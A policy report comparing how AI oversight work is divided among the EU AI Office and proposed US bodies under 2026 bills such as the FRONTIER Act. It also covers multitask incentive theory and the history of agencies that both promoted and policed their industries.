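# How an AI regulator would divide its work: licensing, safety standards, competition, research and international coordination

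## What work would an AI regulator do, and who does it now?

An AI regulator is a public body with legal power over companies that build or sell artificial intelligence. Proposals for a new one mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. American laws and bills usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all regulate some of what these models do, but none has put a single agency in charge of them. Government departments, testing institutes, competition authorities, American states and private auditors each do part of the work.

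A dedicated AI agency would need a mandate, the goals and powers that a statute gives it. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, describes an independent commission that would license developers, set safety standards and assess threats and trends. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, in their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), proposed an oversight body that would also report on the economic effects of AI and cooperate with other enforcers. The European Commission's *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024) gave that office many tasks, including monitoring AI markets and contributing to international cooperation. Together, these lists cover five jobs: licensing, safety standards, competition monitoring, governance research and coordination with foreign regulators.

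### What each job produces

A licence is official permission that a developer, model, activity or auditor needs in order to operate. The licensing office grants it, refuses it, or grants it with conditions. The office's work depends heavily on what needs a licence. ControlAI would require one licence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, another to run a very large data centre, and a third to build an application on a licensed model.

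Work on safety standards produces written rules that define what counts as safe enough or tested enough. "Test the model for dangerous biological knowledge" is a weak standard, and it would be stronger if it specified the test, the passing score and who may run it. American statutes often set only broad principles and leave such details to agencies. The AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* explains that an agency must then publish a draft, take comments and expect review in court, and that the finished rule binds the industry.

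Competition monitoring produces a report on who controls the chips, data centres and models, and whether newcomers can still enter the market. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, can demand non-public information from a whole industry for such a study without suspecting anyone of an offence. Safety rules can also shut newcomers out, and a 2024 bill in the US Congress stated that new requirements on the industry should "not bar new entrants".

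Through governance research, the regulator produces findings on what models can do, what risks they carry, what has gone wrong and whether its own rules have helped. Much of this research relies on evaluations, which are tests of a model's abilities or behaviour used to judge its risks. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing and standards body in the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

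An AI regulator would coordinate with foreign regulators through agreements. Two governments might agree to use the same test method or exchange incident reports. The most ambitious kind of agreement is mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's tests or approvals in place of its own.

### One model, from training to release

A large American company that starts to train a new frontier model needs no licence under present US law, though ControlAI's plan would require one before training began. The company probably does have to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures and limits the severe risks of its models. Lawmakers agree on this duty more than any other. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of nine state, international and industry schemes, found that all nine call for a safety framework, its publication, a risk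 assessment and measures to reduce the risks. A competition authority may already be interested at this stage, because the company may rent its computing power from a firm that also sells rival models.

CAISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their trained models before release. According to the newsletter article *Free to Build*, an executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government early access for up to 30 days, but they may refuse. OpenAI points out that American developers already work with CAISI, have signed the EU's code of practice and have partnered with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research and testing body without regulatory powers. Without some agreement among the US, the EU and the UK, a developer could face three sets of tests for the same danger.

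Somebody also has to check the safety framework, in two ways. Compliance assurance means checking whether the developer does what its framework promises. Adequacy assurance means checking whether the framework is good enough by the public standard. A company that promises only one afternoon of testing, and does it, passes the compliance check but should fail the adequacy check. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, separates the two checks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes an annual compliance audit for large developers. The very largest would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed private auditor, to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

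The next stage is release, and the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 suggests that the government was improvising its role there in the summer of 2026. On 26 June OpenAI released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, because the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an attack on the policy from a think tank hostile to the president, argues that this amounts to licensing. That seems a fair description of the effect, since OpenAI waited for the government's approval. But a licensing law would normally set out who decides and by what criteria, whereas the administration acted without such a law and kept its framework secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, also says the administration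 holds back releases on "unspecified criteria". The delay affected competition too, because for twelve days the trusted partners had the model and their rivals did not.

A regulator's work continues after a model is released. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours. If the danger is grave, a government may want to issue an emergency order that immediately stops or restricts a model's training, internal use or release. In June 2026 the US government had no power designed for this, so it used export controls against two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CSIS says the directive barred people who are not US citizens from using the models, while the Center for American Progress says it withdrew them from the public altogether.

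### The kinds of body, and who holds what

A regulator can demand documents, impose a fine or forbid a sale, within the limits of its statute, while a testing institute can only measure and advise. Governments that signed a statement of intent in Seoul in 2024 described the role of such institutes as research, testing and guidance, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. LawAI's account of the German debate also reports that interest groups there want a planned institute to stay clearly distinct from the regulators. American legislators have made the same distinction in a bill on AI testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the bill specifies that the director gains no new enforcement authority.

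Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write technical documents that companies follow by choice unless a law or contract makes them binding. Competition authorities police mergers, cartels and the abuse of market power, but have no mandate to decide whether a product is safe.

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private industry body that makes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does this for American stockbrokers, but frontier AI developers have no SRO. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) probably comes closest to proposing one. Under its plan, private bodies authorised by government would certify developers, who would join voluntarily in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.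 These bodies would have a narrower role than an SRO, because they would judge companies against a standard but would not govern the industry.

The table gives the main holders of each job in 2026.

| Job | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | No licensing statute; the White House and the Commerce Department have held back or restricted models | No licence for frontier models | No licence for general-purpose models, which carry legal duties instead |
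| Safety standards | California, New York and Illinois by statute; NIST and CAISI by voluntary guidance | AISI by guidance; sector regulators within their own fields | AI Office, through codes of practice and requests to standards bodies |
| Competition monitoring | FTC and Justice Department | Competition and Markets Authority | The Commission's competition department; AI Office for AI markets |
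| Governance research | CAISI | AISI | AI Office, with a scientific panel |
| Foreign coordination | Commerce and State Departments | AISI and the science ministry | AI Office, with other Commission departments |

The EU's AI Office comes closest to a single regulator. It develops evaluation methods, investigates possible breaches, helps to prepare the Commission's decisions and monitors the market. But it is part of a Commission department, and its founding decision also requires it to support the spread of AI and the EU's economic growth. Britain relies on regulators with older remits. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act and is preparing binding codes on how online platforms design their algorithms, according to AICI's *Global Directory*. This work covers some uses of AI, but it does not include judging whether a new frontier model is safe to release.

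### Three levels at which to divide the work

A legislature can divide the jobs between offices of one agency. ControlAI's plan does this, with commissioners at the top, a board that sets licensing thresholds and can order a shutdown, and a scientific group that advises it. The offices may still disagree, but they have a common superior.

A government can also divide these jobs between agencies. The June 2026 executive order has the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, NIST and two White House offices jointly decide, through a classified process, which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). A bill summarized by the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn would separate the jobs more clearly. The FTC would write rules on minimum safeguards, the Department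 of Homeland Security would receive developers' reports on catastrophic risk, and the White House science office would review that part of the law every year.

Finally, the work could be divided between government and private bodies. Under a model bill from the Center for AI Policy (2025), an advocacy group, private auditors would certify that a developer had adequate safeguards, and a new federal office would review the audit before issuing a permit. Private auditors may hire scarce experts faster. But they may also depend on the companies they judge for income, which raises the risk of capture, in which an overseer serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. Public agencies run that risk too, which is why Blumenthal and Hawley wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for their agency's staff.

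Most real plans combine the levels. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a private IVO that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who alone could issue the emergency order.

### From an "FDA for algorithms" to the bills of 2026

The usual model for an AI regulator is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which gained the power to review drugs before sale in 1938. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts the scandal of the year before, when a medicine that nobody had tested for toxicity killed patients across the country. In 2017 the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a similar agency for software in *An FDA for Algorithms*. He doubted that criminal law and private lawsuits could deal with dangerous algorithms. His agency would sort algorithms into classes by design, complexity and potential for harm, and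 keep the riskiest off the market until it had approved them.

The following year the advocacy group Public Knowledge suggested a more limited federal authority, as Axios reported in *How an AI agency could help government wrangle autonomous machines*. The authority would lend expertise to existing regulators, look for gaps in the law and coordinate policy towards other countries, but it would not have broad powers to make rules.

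Licensing became central to the debate in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license the most capable systems, with set safety tests and independent audits. A history by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, collects his testimony and other views from the time. Markus Anderljung and colleagues thought that requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model, and perhaps to develop one, would prevent harm better than enforcement afterwards. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson thought licensing would lead to "technological stagnation". The institute liked the burden that prior approval puts on companies, but worried that it could become "check-box certification".

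Congress passed none of this. The Center for AI Policy's earlier draft, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposed a dedicated federal administration for frontier systems, but it remained a draft. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal tried again with a bill requiring testing before release, this time inside the Department of Energy, as described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. States had more success with less demanding bills. California's governor vetoed a demanding bill in 2024 and signed a lighter one in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with statutes.

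Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, revived the idea in Washington because it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. In May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering an order that would allow models to be released to the public only after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". Later that month President Trump cancelled the signing of a planned order on the day it was due to take place, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). The order he signed in June expressly disclaims any mandatory licence. The export controls on Mythos and Fable followed about ten days later.

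That same June, OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law, which would build on CAISI and the state statutes. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the plan provision by provision. Congress has moved in a similar direction. The draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would strengthen CAISI without creating a new agency. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, observed that the draft relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto before release. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the bill on 23 July. The bill would require auditors to be licensed, but a developer could train and release a model without a licence unless the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk and issued an emergency order.

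## How do existing bodies and current bills divide the work?

The EU's AI Office is the only body in this comparison that has legal powers over frontier developers. The American designs are still bills, drafts and proposals, and they differ mainly in which official would receive developers' reports, write the rules and stop a dangerous model.

### The EU AI Office

*European AI Office*, the European Commission's official description of the office, lists six units and, outside them, a Lead Scientific Advisor and an International Affairs Advisor. Judging by their names, two units supervise AI (Regulation and Compliance, and AI Safety) and four promote or apply it (Excellence in AI and Robotics, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science). The number of units does not show where most of the staff work.

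Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to compel developers of general-purpose models to cooperate. Christoph (2026) describes three powers designed to escalate in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office can first demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and other evidence of compliance. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. If it then finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

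The office's research is formally linked to enforcement. Its Scientific Panel of independent experts cannot punish anyone, but an official alert from the panel about a systemic risk is enough to justify an evaluation, even if the office has not exhausted its requests for documents.

The Commission itself imposes the fines, which can reach 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than 9 billion euros. He contrasts this centralised enforcement with that of EU privacy law, which 27 national authorities enforce with uneven resources and inconsistent results.

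Much of the office's work will probably be negotiation. Before it demands access or corrective measures, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. EU competition law has a very similar procedure. The office also drew up the voluntary code of practice with developers and other experts. The Commission has told companies that those that don't sign, of which Meta is the most prominent, can expect more requests for information. The same office therefore helps to write the standard and decides how closely to inspect companies that decline to sign it.

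The office does not license models. It can have a model taken off the market, but a developer does not need its permission to put one there. Its competition work is limited to monitoring AI markets, and none of its six units has that work in its name. The office also has the task of improving the EU's "competitiveness", which is how well European firms do against foreign ones. That is a different goal from competition, which gives customers a choice of firms. For example, a single European champion with no rivals at home might make the EU more competitive but leave customers with less choice.

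The office has an adviser for foreign coordination but no unit, although its tasks include working with similar institutions abroad and helping to develop international agreements. Within the EU, national authorities also do part of the supervision of AI, and a board with a representative from each member state coordinates them. An amending law known as the AI omnibus, on which negotiators reached political agreement in May 2026, would shift more of this supervision to the office. In its proposed form, it would make the office the only supervisor of any AI system whose developer also built the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms.

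### The June draft: building on CAISI

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a US discussion draft published in June 2026, would expand an existing body, CAISI, and establish it in statute under a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. According to a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, CAISI would write voluntary standards for AI security, evaluate AI systems, monitor progress in the field and license the IVOs that audit developers. Developers would report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone might die or suffer serious injury.

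CAISI would thus do much of the work on standards, research and licensing. However, its standards would not be binding, and it would license auditors rather than models. It would have no power to punish violations, so the federal and state attorneys general would take them to court.

The draft spreads the rest of the work across the government. The Secretary of Energy and the head of NIST would jointly lead American work on international technical standards and form coalitions with like-minded governments. China could join only if the US Trade Representative certified that it complied with World Trade Organization rules. The same two officials would run a programme of test facilities for AI systems, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to ensure that it did not duplicate other work. The Department of Labor would study the effect on jobs through a new research hub. Governance research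 would therefore be split among at least three bodies, and none would be clearly responsible for a finding that touched on both safety and employment.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) published a Q&A with the draft that lists the bodies CAISI would collaborate with, including the Departments of Justice, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, the White House science office, the intelligence agencies and other agencies "as appropriate". The Q&A does not name the FTC or the State Department, which already do much of the American work on competition and diplomacy.

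On 25 June, the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill's text calls the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation (House Science Committee, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce, acting through an Under Secretary for Standards and Innovation, would have to set it up within 60 days.

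### The July bill: one Under Secretary

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, instead gives nearly all the administrative work to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It does not mention CAISI. LegiScan's public record of the bill, *US HB9925* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee.

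Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Under Secretary's first job would be to write three sets of rules within 180 days of enactment. One would set the minimum contents of a developer's safety framework, another would govern the licensing and supervision of IVOs, and the third would define when a change to a model or a framework is large enough to trigger new duties.

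The bill itself sets the level of safety that auditors must look for. A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

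That definition does not specify how to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. Anyone who wants to become an IVO would have to propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. In practice, private auditors would draft much of the working standard, and two auditors could well end up with different tests for the same danger.

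The bill uses the common threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers it covers, and its heavier duties fall on developers above certain levels of revenue and AI spending. The Under Secretary could also raise these thresholds but not lower them, which looks like a mistake. The bill asks the official to consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms, and such advances mean that a model of a given ability needs less computation. If dangerous models became possible at 10^25 operations, covering them would require a new act of Congress.

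Most of the information would go to the same office. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Larger developers would normally also send a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which outsiders would otherwise have little chance of seeing. IVOs would submit a report on each of the largest developers at least every six months. When a developer blacked out part of a published document, the Under Secretary would receive the full version. From 2028, Congress and the President would get an annual report on incidents, with the developers' names removed.

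These reports make up most of the research work under the bill. The government could learn a lot from them about what is going wrong inside the companies. But the Under Secretary would mostly learn about the problems that developers and their auditors chose to look for, since the bill leaves the examination of models to private bodies. A testing institute such as CAISI could check their findings independently, but the bill does not connect it to their work.

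The bill also includes a registration requirement that resembles a licence. A large developer would have to file a disclosure statement about its owners, offices and contacts, and pay a fee, before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. The penalty for failing to do so would be $10,000 a day. But the bill states no ground on which the Under Secretary could reject a complete and truthful statement, so the government would learn who is building frontier models but could not use registration to choose among them.

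### Powers the Under Secretary would not have

The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce the power to stop a model through two kinds of emergency order, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in a federal court in Washington. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

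This would be the only way for any part of the federal government to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The provision seems meant to prevent improvised restrictions such as the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models. It might not prevent a repeat, though, because an administration could still give a different reason.

The Under Secretary also could not take a developer to court. The federal Attorney General could seek up to $1 million per day for each ordinary violation. State attorneys general could do the same if they had opted in to receive the developers' reports, but a state's case would pause if the federal Attorney General sued over the same violations. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would report every year on whether the IVOs were still independent of the AI industry.

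So the official who knew most about a developer would depend on others to act against it. There are good reasons to keep investigators and prosecutors apart, and many American agencies already rely on the Justice Department to litigate for them. The drawbacks are delay and the risk that a busy Attorney General has other priorities. The opt-in for the states reduces that risk because any one of them could bring a case on its own.

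### An office created in one line

Critics of the July bill have pointed out that it creates this powerful official in a single line of its definitions, which refers to the Under Secretary "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". No later section establishes an office, authorises a budget for it or gives it special hiring powers, all of which the June draft did for CAISI. The method of appointment is also odd, because the President nominates the other under secretaries of commerce and the Senate confirms them, whereas this one would need only the Secretary's approval. The drafters most likely took the terms of the CAISI director's appointment from the June draft and applied them to a more senior title.

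The criticism is fair, and the problems go beyond drafting. The Under Secretary would owe the job to the Secretary, who also decides on emergency orders, so an official who thought a model dangerous would be in a weak position to press an unwilling Secretary to act. The 180-day deadlines would also start before anyone had been appointed or had hired staff.

Trahan published a revised version on 19 November 2026. It would create an Office of AI Security led by an assistant secretary, who would need Senate confirmation. An assistant secretary ranks below an under secretary, but this one would have an office to run and would face public questions from senators before starting the job.

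### The bills of November and December

On the day Trahan published her revision, three other members of the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor, said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work.

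By early December the outline had become a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced his own bill, the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it establish a system of evaluations for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, because it would require the regulator's approval before an advanced model is released. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

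The three bills also leave more of the work to the states. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. None of the December versions would override stronger state laws. If one of them passed, California or New York could keep setting standards above the federal minimum, and developers would have to follow the stricter rules.

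Some senators would rather use an existing agency. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported in September on a measure under which the FTC would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill would also rely on the FTC. The FTC has investigators, lawyers and long experience of suing companies that mislead the public, but much less experience of judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

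While Congress considers these options, the White House has been taking on more of the work. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House by November, and the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. The July bill would place a similar requirement on the largest developers, but it would also create a system for licensing the auditors.

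### Earlier designs for a dedicated office

An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress, from Senators Mitt Romney and Jack Reed in 2024, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The bill provided for oversight of frontier models, certain advanced chips and infrastructure-as-a-service (computing power that customers rent over the internet). Its scope was broader than that of the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers and their auditors. A regulator that could also see who was buying chips and renting computing power would be more likely to find a developer that had failed to register.

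The Center for AI Policy's 2025 model bill would create a federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, to review private audits before issuing permits. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government approves auditors and leaves them to judge developers, without reviewing each audit. Government review should catch some careless or lenient audits, but it would require the government to employ people who can tell a good audit from a bad one. The FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors for most of that expertise.

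### A private rule-maker under public supervision

In July 2026 Google, the Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, backed a different division of the work, with a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for frontier AI. A government agency can supervise such a body, as happens in American stockbroking. The Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve most changes to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority's rules, and it can review the penalties that the authority imposes on brokers.

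An SRO would have more power than the IVOs in the FRONTIER Act. An IVO examines a developer against a government-approved standard, and it can lose its licence to a better auditor. An SRO would usually be the only body of its kind, and it would both write and apply the standard. It could update its rules quickly and draw on the industry's own experts. But its members would be the companies it regulates, so the supervising agency would need enough knowledge of its own to notice when a rule was too weak, and it might lack that knowledge if it had handed over all its technical work.

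In early December, all three of the main frontier AI bills in Congress still relied on more conventional designs with a government regulator.

### Which jobs are left out?

The table compares the EU's office with three of the American designs. "No holder" means the text assigns the job to nobody, so existing departments would keep doing whatever they do now.

| Design | Licensing | Safety standards | Competition | Research | Foreign coordination |
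|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | No licence; the office can have a model restricted or withdrawn | AI Office, through codes of practice and guidelines | AI Office monitors markets; the competition department enforces | AI Office, with its Scientific Panel | AI Office, with an International Affairs Advisor |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | CAISI, for auditors only | CAISI, by voluntary guidance | No holder | CAISI for models; Energy and NIST for test facilities; Labor for jobs | Secretary of Energy and NIST |
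| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Under Secretary, for auditors only; Secretary of Commerce can stop a model | Under Secretary, with methods proposed by auditors | No holder | Under Secretary, from developers' and auditors' reports | No holder |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Emergency power to stop a model | New regulator in Commerce | Absent from the sponsors' announcement | New regulator in Commerce, through evaluations | Absent from the sponsors' announcement |

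Competition is the job that legislators most often leave out. The closest the FRONTIER Act comes to addressing it is through size thresholds. Only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework and pay for an annual audit. The adequacy assessment by an IVO would apply only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These thresholds protect small firms from the heaviest costs, but the bill doesn't require anyone to check whether the rules help the largest developers keep rivals out. It does order a yearly study of the market for auditors.

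The June draft gave part of foreign coordination to the Secretary of Energy and NIST, but the July bill dropped this. The only related requirement left is that a developer's framework explain how it takes account of widely accepted national, international and industry practices. American developers would therefore mostly decide for themselves whether to follow foreign standards, and the Under Secretary would have no specific duty to talk to the AI Office or AISI.

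Part of the reason may be procedural. In the House, the Judiciary Committee handles antitrust law and the Foreign Affairs Committee handles foreign relations. A bill that covered either subject would probably have to go through another committee, and the FRONTIER Act already has two.

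## Does an agency with several goals neglect some of them?

An agency may neglect a job even when a statute assigns it. Officials have limited time, and when two goals compete for it, they have reason to favour the one whose results their superiors can see. An economic model explains how this happens, and the history of American nuclear, aviation and offshore-oil regulation gives some evidence on whether breaking up an agency helps.

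### A bonus for timely licences

Suppose an official works 40 hours a week and divides them between processing licence applications and preventing accidents. The head of the agency can count the licences issued on time, but prevented accidents can't be counted. Both kinds of work have diminishing returns, so let the public benefit be the square root of the hours spent on licences plus the square root of the hours spent on safety. An even split gives √20 + √20, or about 8.9.

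Now the head offers a bonus for every licence issued on time. The official finds both kinds of work equally tiring and therefore spends all 40 hours on licences, so the benefit falls to √40, or about 6.3. The public loses nearly 30 per cent of the benefit, although the official is honest and works as hard as before.

These numbers are only an illustration, but the mechanism is the one in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), an economics article on how to pay people who have several tasks. In one of its examples, teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores may spend less time on creative thinking and good writing, which the tests don't cover.

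Paying a bonus for safety as well, the obvious remedy, is expensive in the model. A worker's pay is a fixed salary plus a bonus rate multiplied by a measured result, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck. Workers who dislike risk need compensation for the luck. This costs ½rα²σ², where r is the strength of their dislike, α is the bonus rate and σ² is the variance of the luck, so doubling the bonus rate quadruples the cost. Serious accidents are so rare that a few years without one are little evidence of how well an official has worked, so a safety bonus large enough to compete with the one for licences would mostly reward luck.

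Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes for the same time. In some cases the best contract is a flat salary. Employers can also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. An agency could then reward its licensing officer for speed without taking time away from accident inspections.

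Redesign would not solve the problem inside the licensing office, though, because it is much easier to see how long a licence review took than how carefully the official read the application.

### From one official to a whole agency

Governments rarely pay officials by results, but the legal scholar Eric Biber argues in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that the model still applies to whole agencies. He points out that Congress can cut an agency's budget, shrink its jurisdiction or summon its head to an unpleasant hearing, and the President can dismiss its appointed leaders. These incentives are cruder than a bonus, but like a bonus they depend on what outsiders can observe.

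Biber predicts that agencies will tend to neglect a goal if it is hard to measure and gets in the way of a more measurable one. Goals that support each other are much less of a problem. For example, an AI office that tests models will probably write better safety standards because of it. The prediction doesn't depend on regulatory capture. Officials who sincerely share all of the legislature's goals may still neglect one of them, because the legislature cannot be sure of their sincerity and judges them by what it can measure.

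Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which could count timber much more easily than assess wildlife. A 1960 law told the service to manage the national forests for recreation, water and wildlife as well as timber. It still strongly favoured timber for years, and changed most in the later 1980s and 1990s, partly because it had hired people from a wider range of professions. But Congress had also kept asking for higher timber sales when it set the budget. Biber acknowledges that the service may have been giving Congress what it really wanted, in which case a different design would have helped little.

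Congress has several remedies when it does want a change. It can take a decision back, as it did in 1964 when it reserved the power to designate wilderness areas. It can press the agency to hire different people and to develop measures of the neglected goal. It can also give a second agency the right to comment on the first one's decisions or to block them. Economists most often suggest splitting the agency, but Biber expects this to be of limited use because many goals are too closely connected. If one agency managed logging and another managed grazing, they would still have to agree on what to do with the same land, and a third agency that settled their disputes would itself have several goals.

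In *Why Who Does What Matters*, law professors Hyman and Kovacic (2014), one of them a former member of the FTC, ask which functions belong together. They offer seven criteria, which they call "squishy". The first is coherence, meaning that the functions share clients, inputs or a way of thinking. Others include a clear public reputation and enough staff, powers and knowledge for the work.

Licensing, standards and research on frontier models form a coherent set of duties, since they involve the same few companies and the same scarce engineers. Promoting the AI industry involves those companies and engineers too, but its aims can conflict with those of safety regulation. Hyman and Kovacic treat such conflict as a separate problem from giving an agency unrelated duties.

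### Agencies that promoted what they policed

The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both developing nuclear power and keeping it safe. During the 1960s and early 1970s, critics increasingly alleged that its safety programmes were too weak to prevent a disaster or limit the damage from one. Congress split the commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and the development work went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

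Five years after the split, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's work. That is not too surprising, since the NRC had inherited staff and practices from its predecessor. This suggests that a new mandate changes an organisation slowly. It doesn't prove that the split was useless, because the undivided commission might have done worse.

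The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to have a duty to promote commercial aviation as well as to keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing 110 people, and critics blamed the conflict between these duties. Congress amended the law that year to remove the dual mandate, but it did not move any of the FAA's work to another agency.

Hyman and Kovacic report that the amendment had only a limited effect on the FAA's culture. Their source is a 1997 book by Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department and a fierce critic of the FAA, which was published too soon after the amendment to show much about its lasting effects. The amendment was also less thorough than its reputation suggests, since the statute as it stood in 2000, which Biber quotes, still directed the FAA's head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

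Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the FAA had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees. The agency may have done so because it was still friendly towards industry, or because it lacked enough engineers to do the work itself.

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased offshore tracts to oil companies, regulated the safety of their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and several million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would divide the service into three. A revenue office opened that October, and separate bureaus for leasing and safety followed a year later. In 2016 Congress's audit office reported that the safety bureau's restructuring had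 not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

### Do combined agencies usually do worse?

These cases are famous partly because something went wrong, so they can't show how combined agencies usually perform. Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar, tried to find out in a dissertation, *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), which he developed into a book of the same title (Carrigan, 2017).

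Under George W. Bush, the White House budget office scored nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies. For each agency, he averaged the part of the scores that measured whether programmes had achieved their goals, giving more weight to better-funded programmes. He then compared agencies that only regulated, those that did no regulation, and those that combined regulation with other work. He also used a federal staff survey to check whether people in the combined agencies were more confused about their goals.

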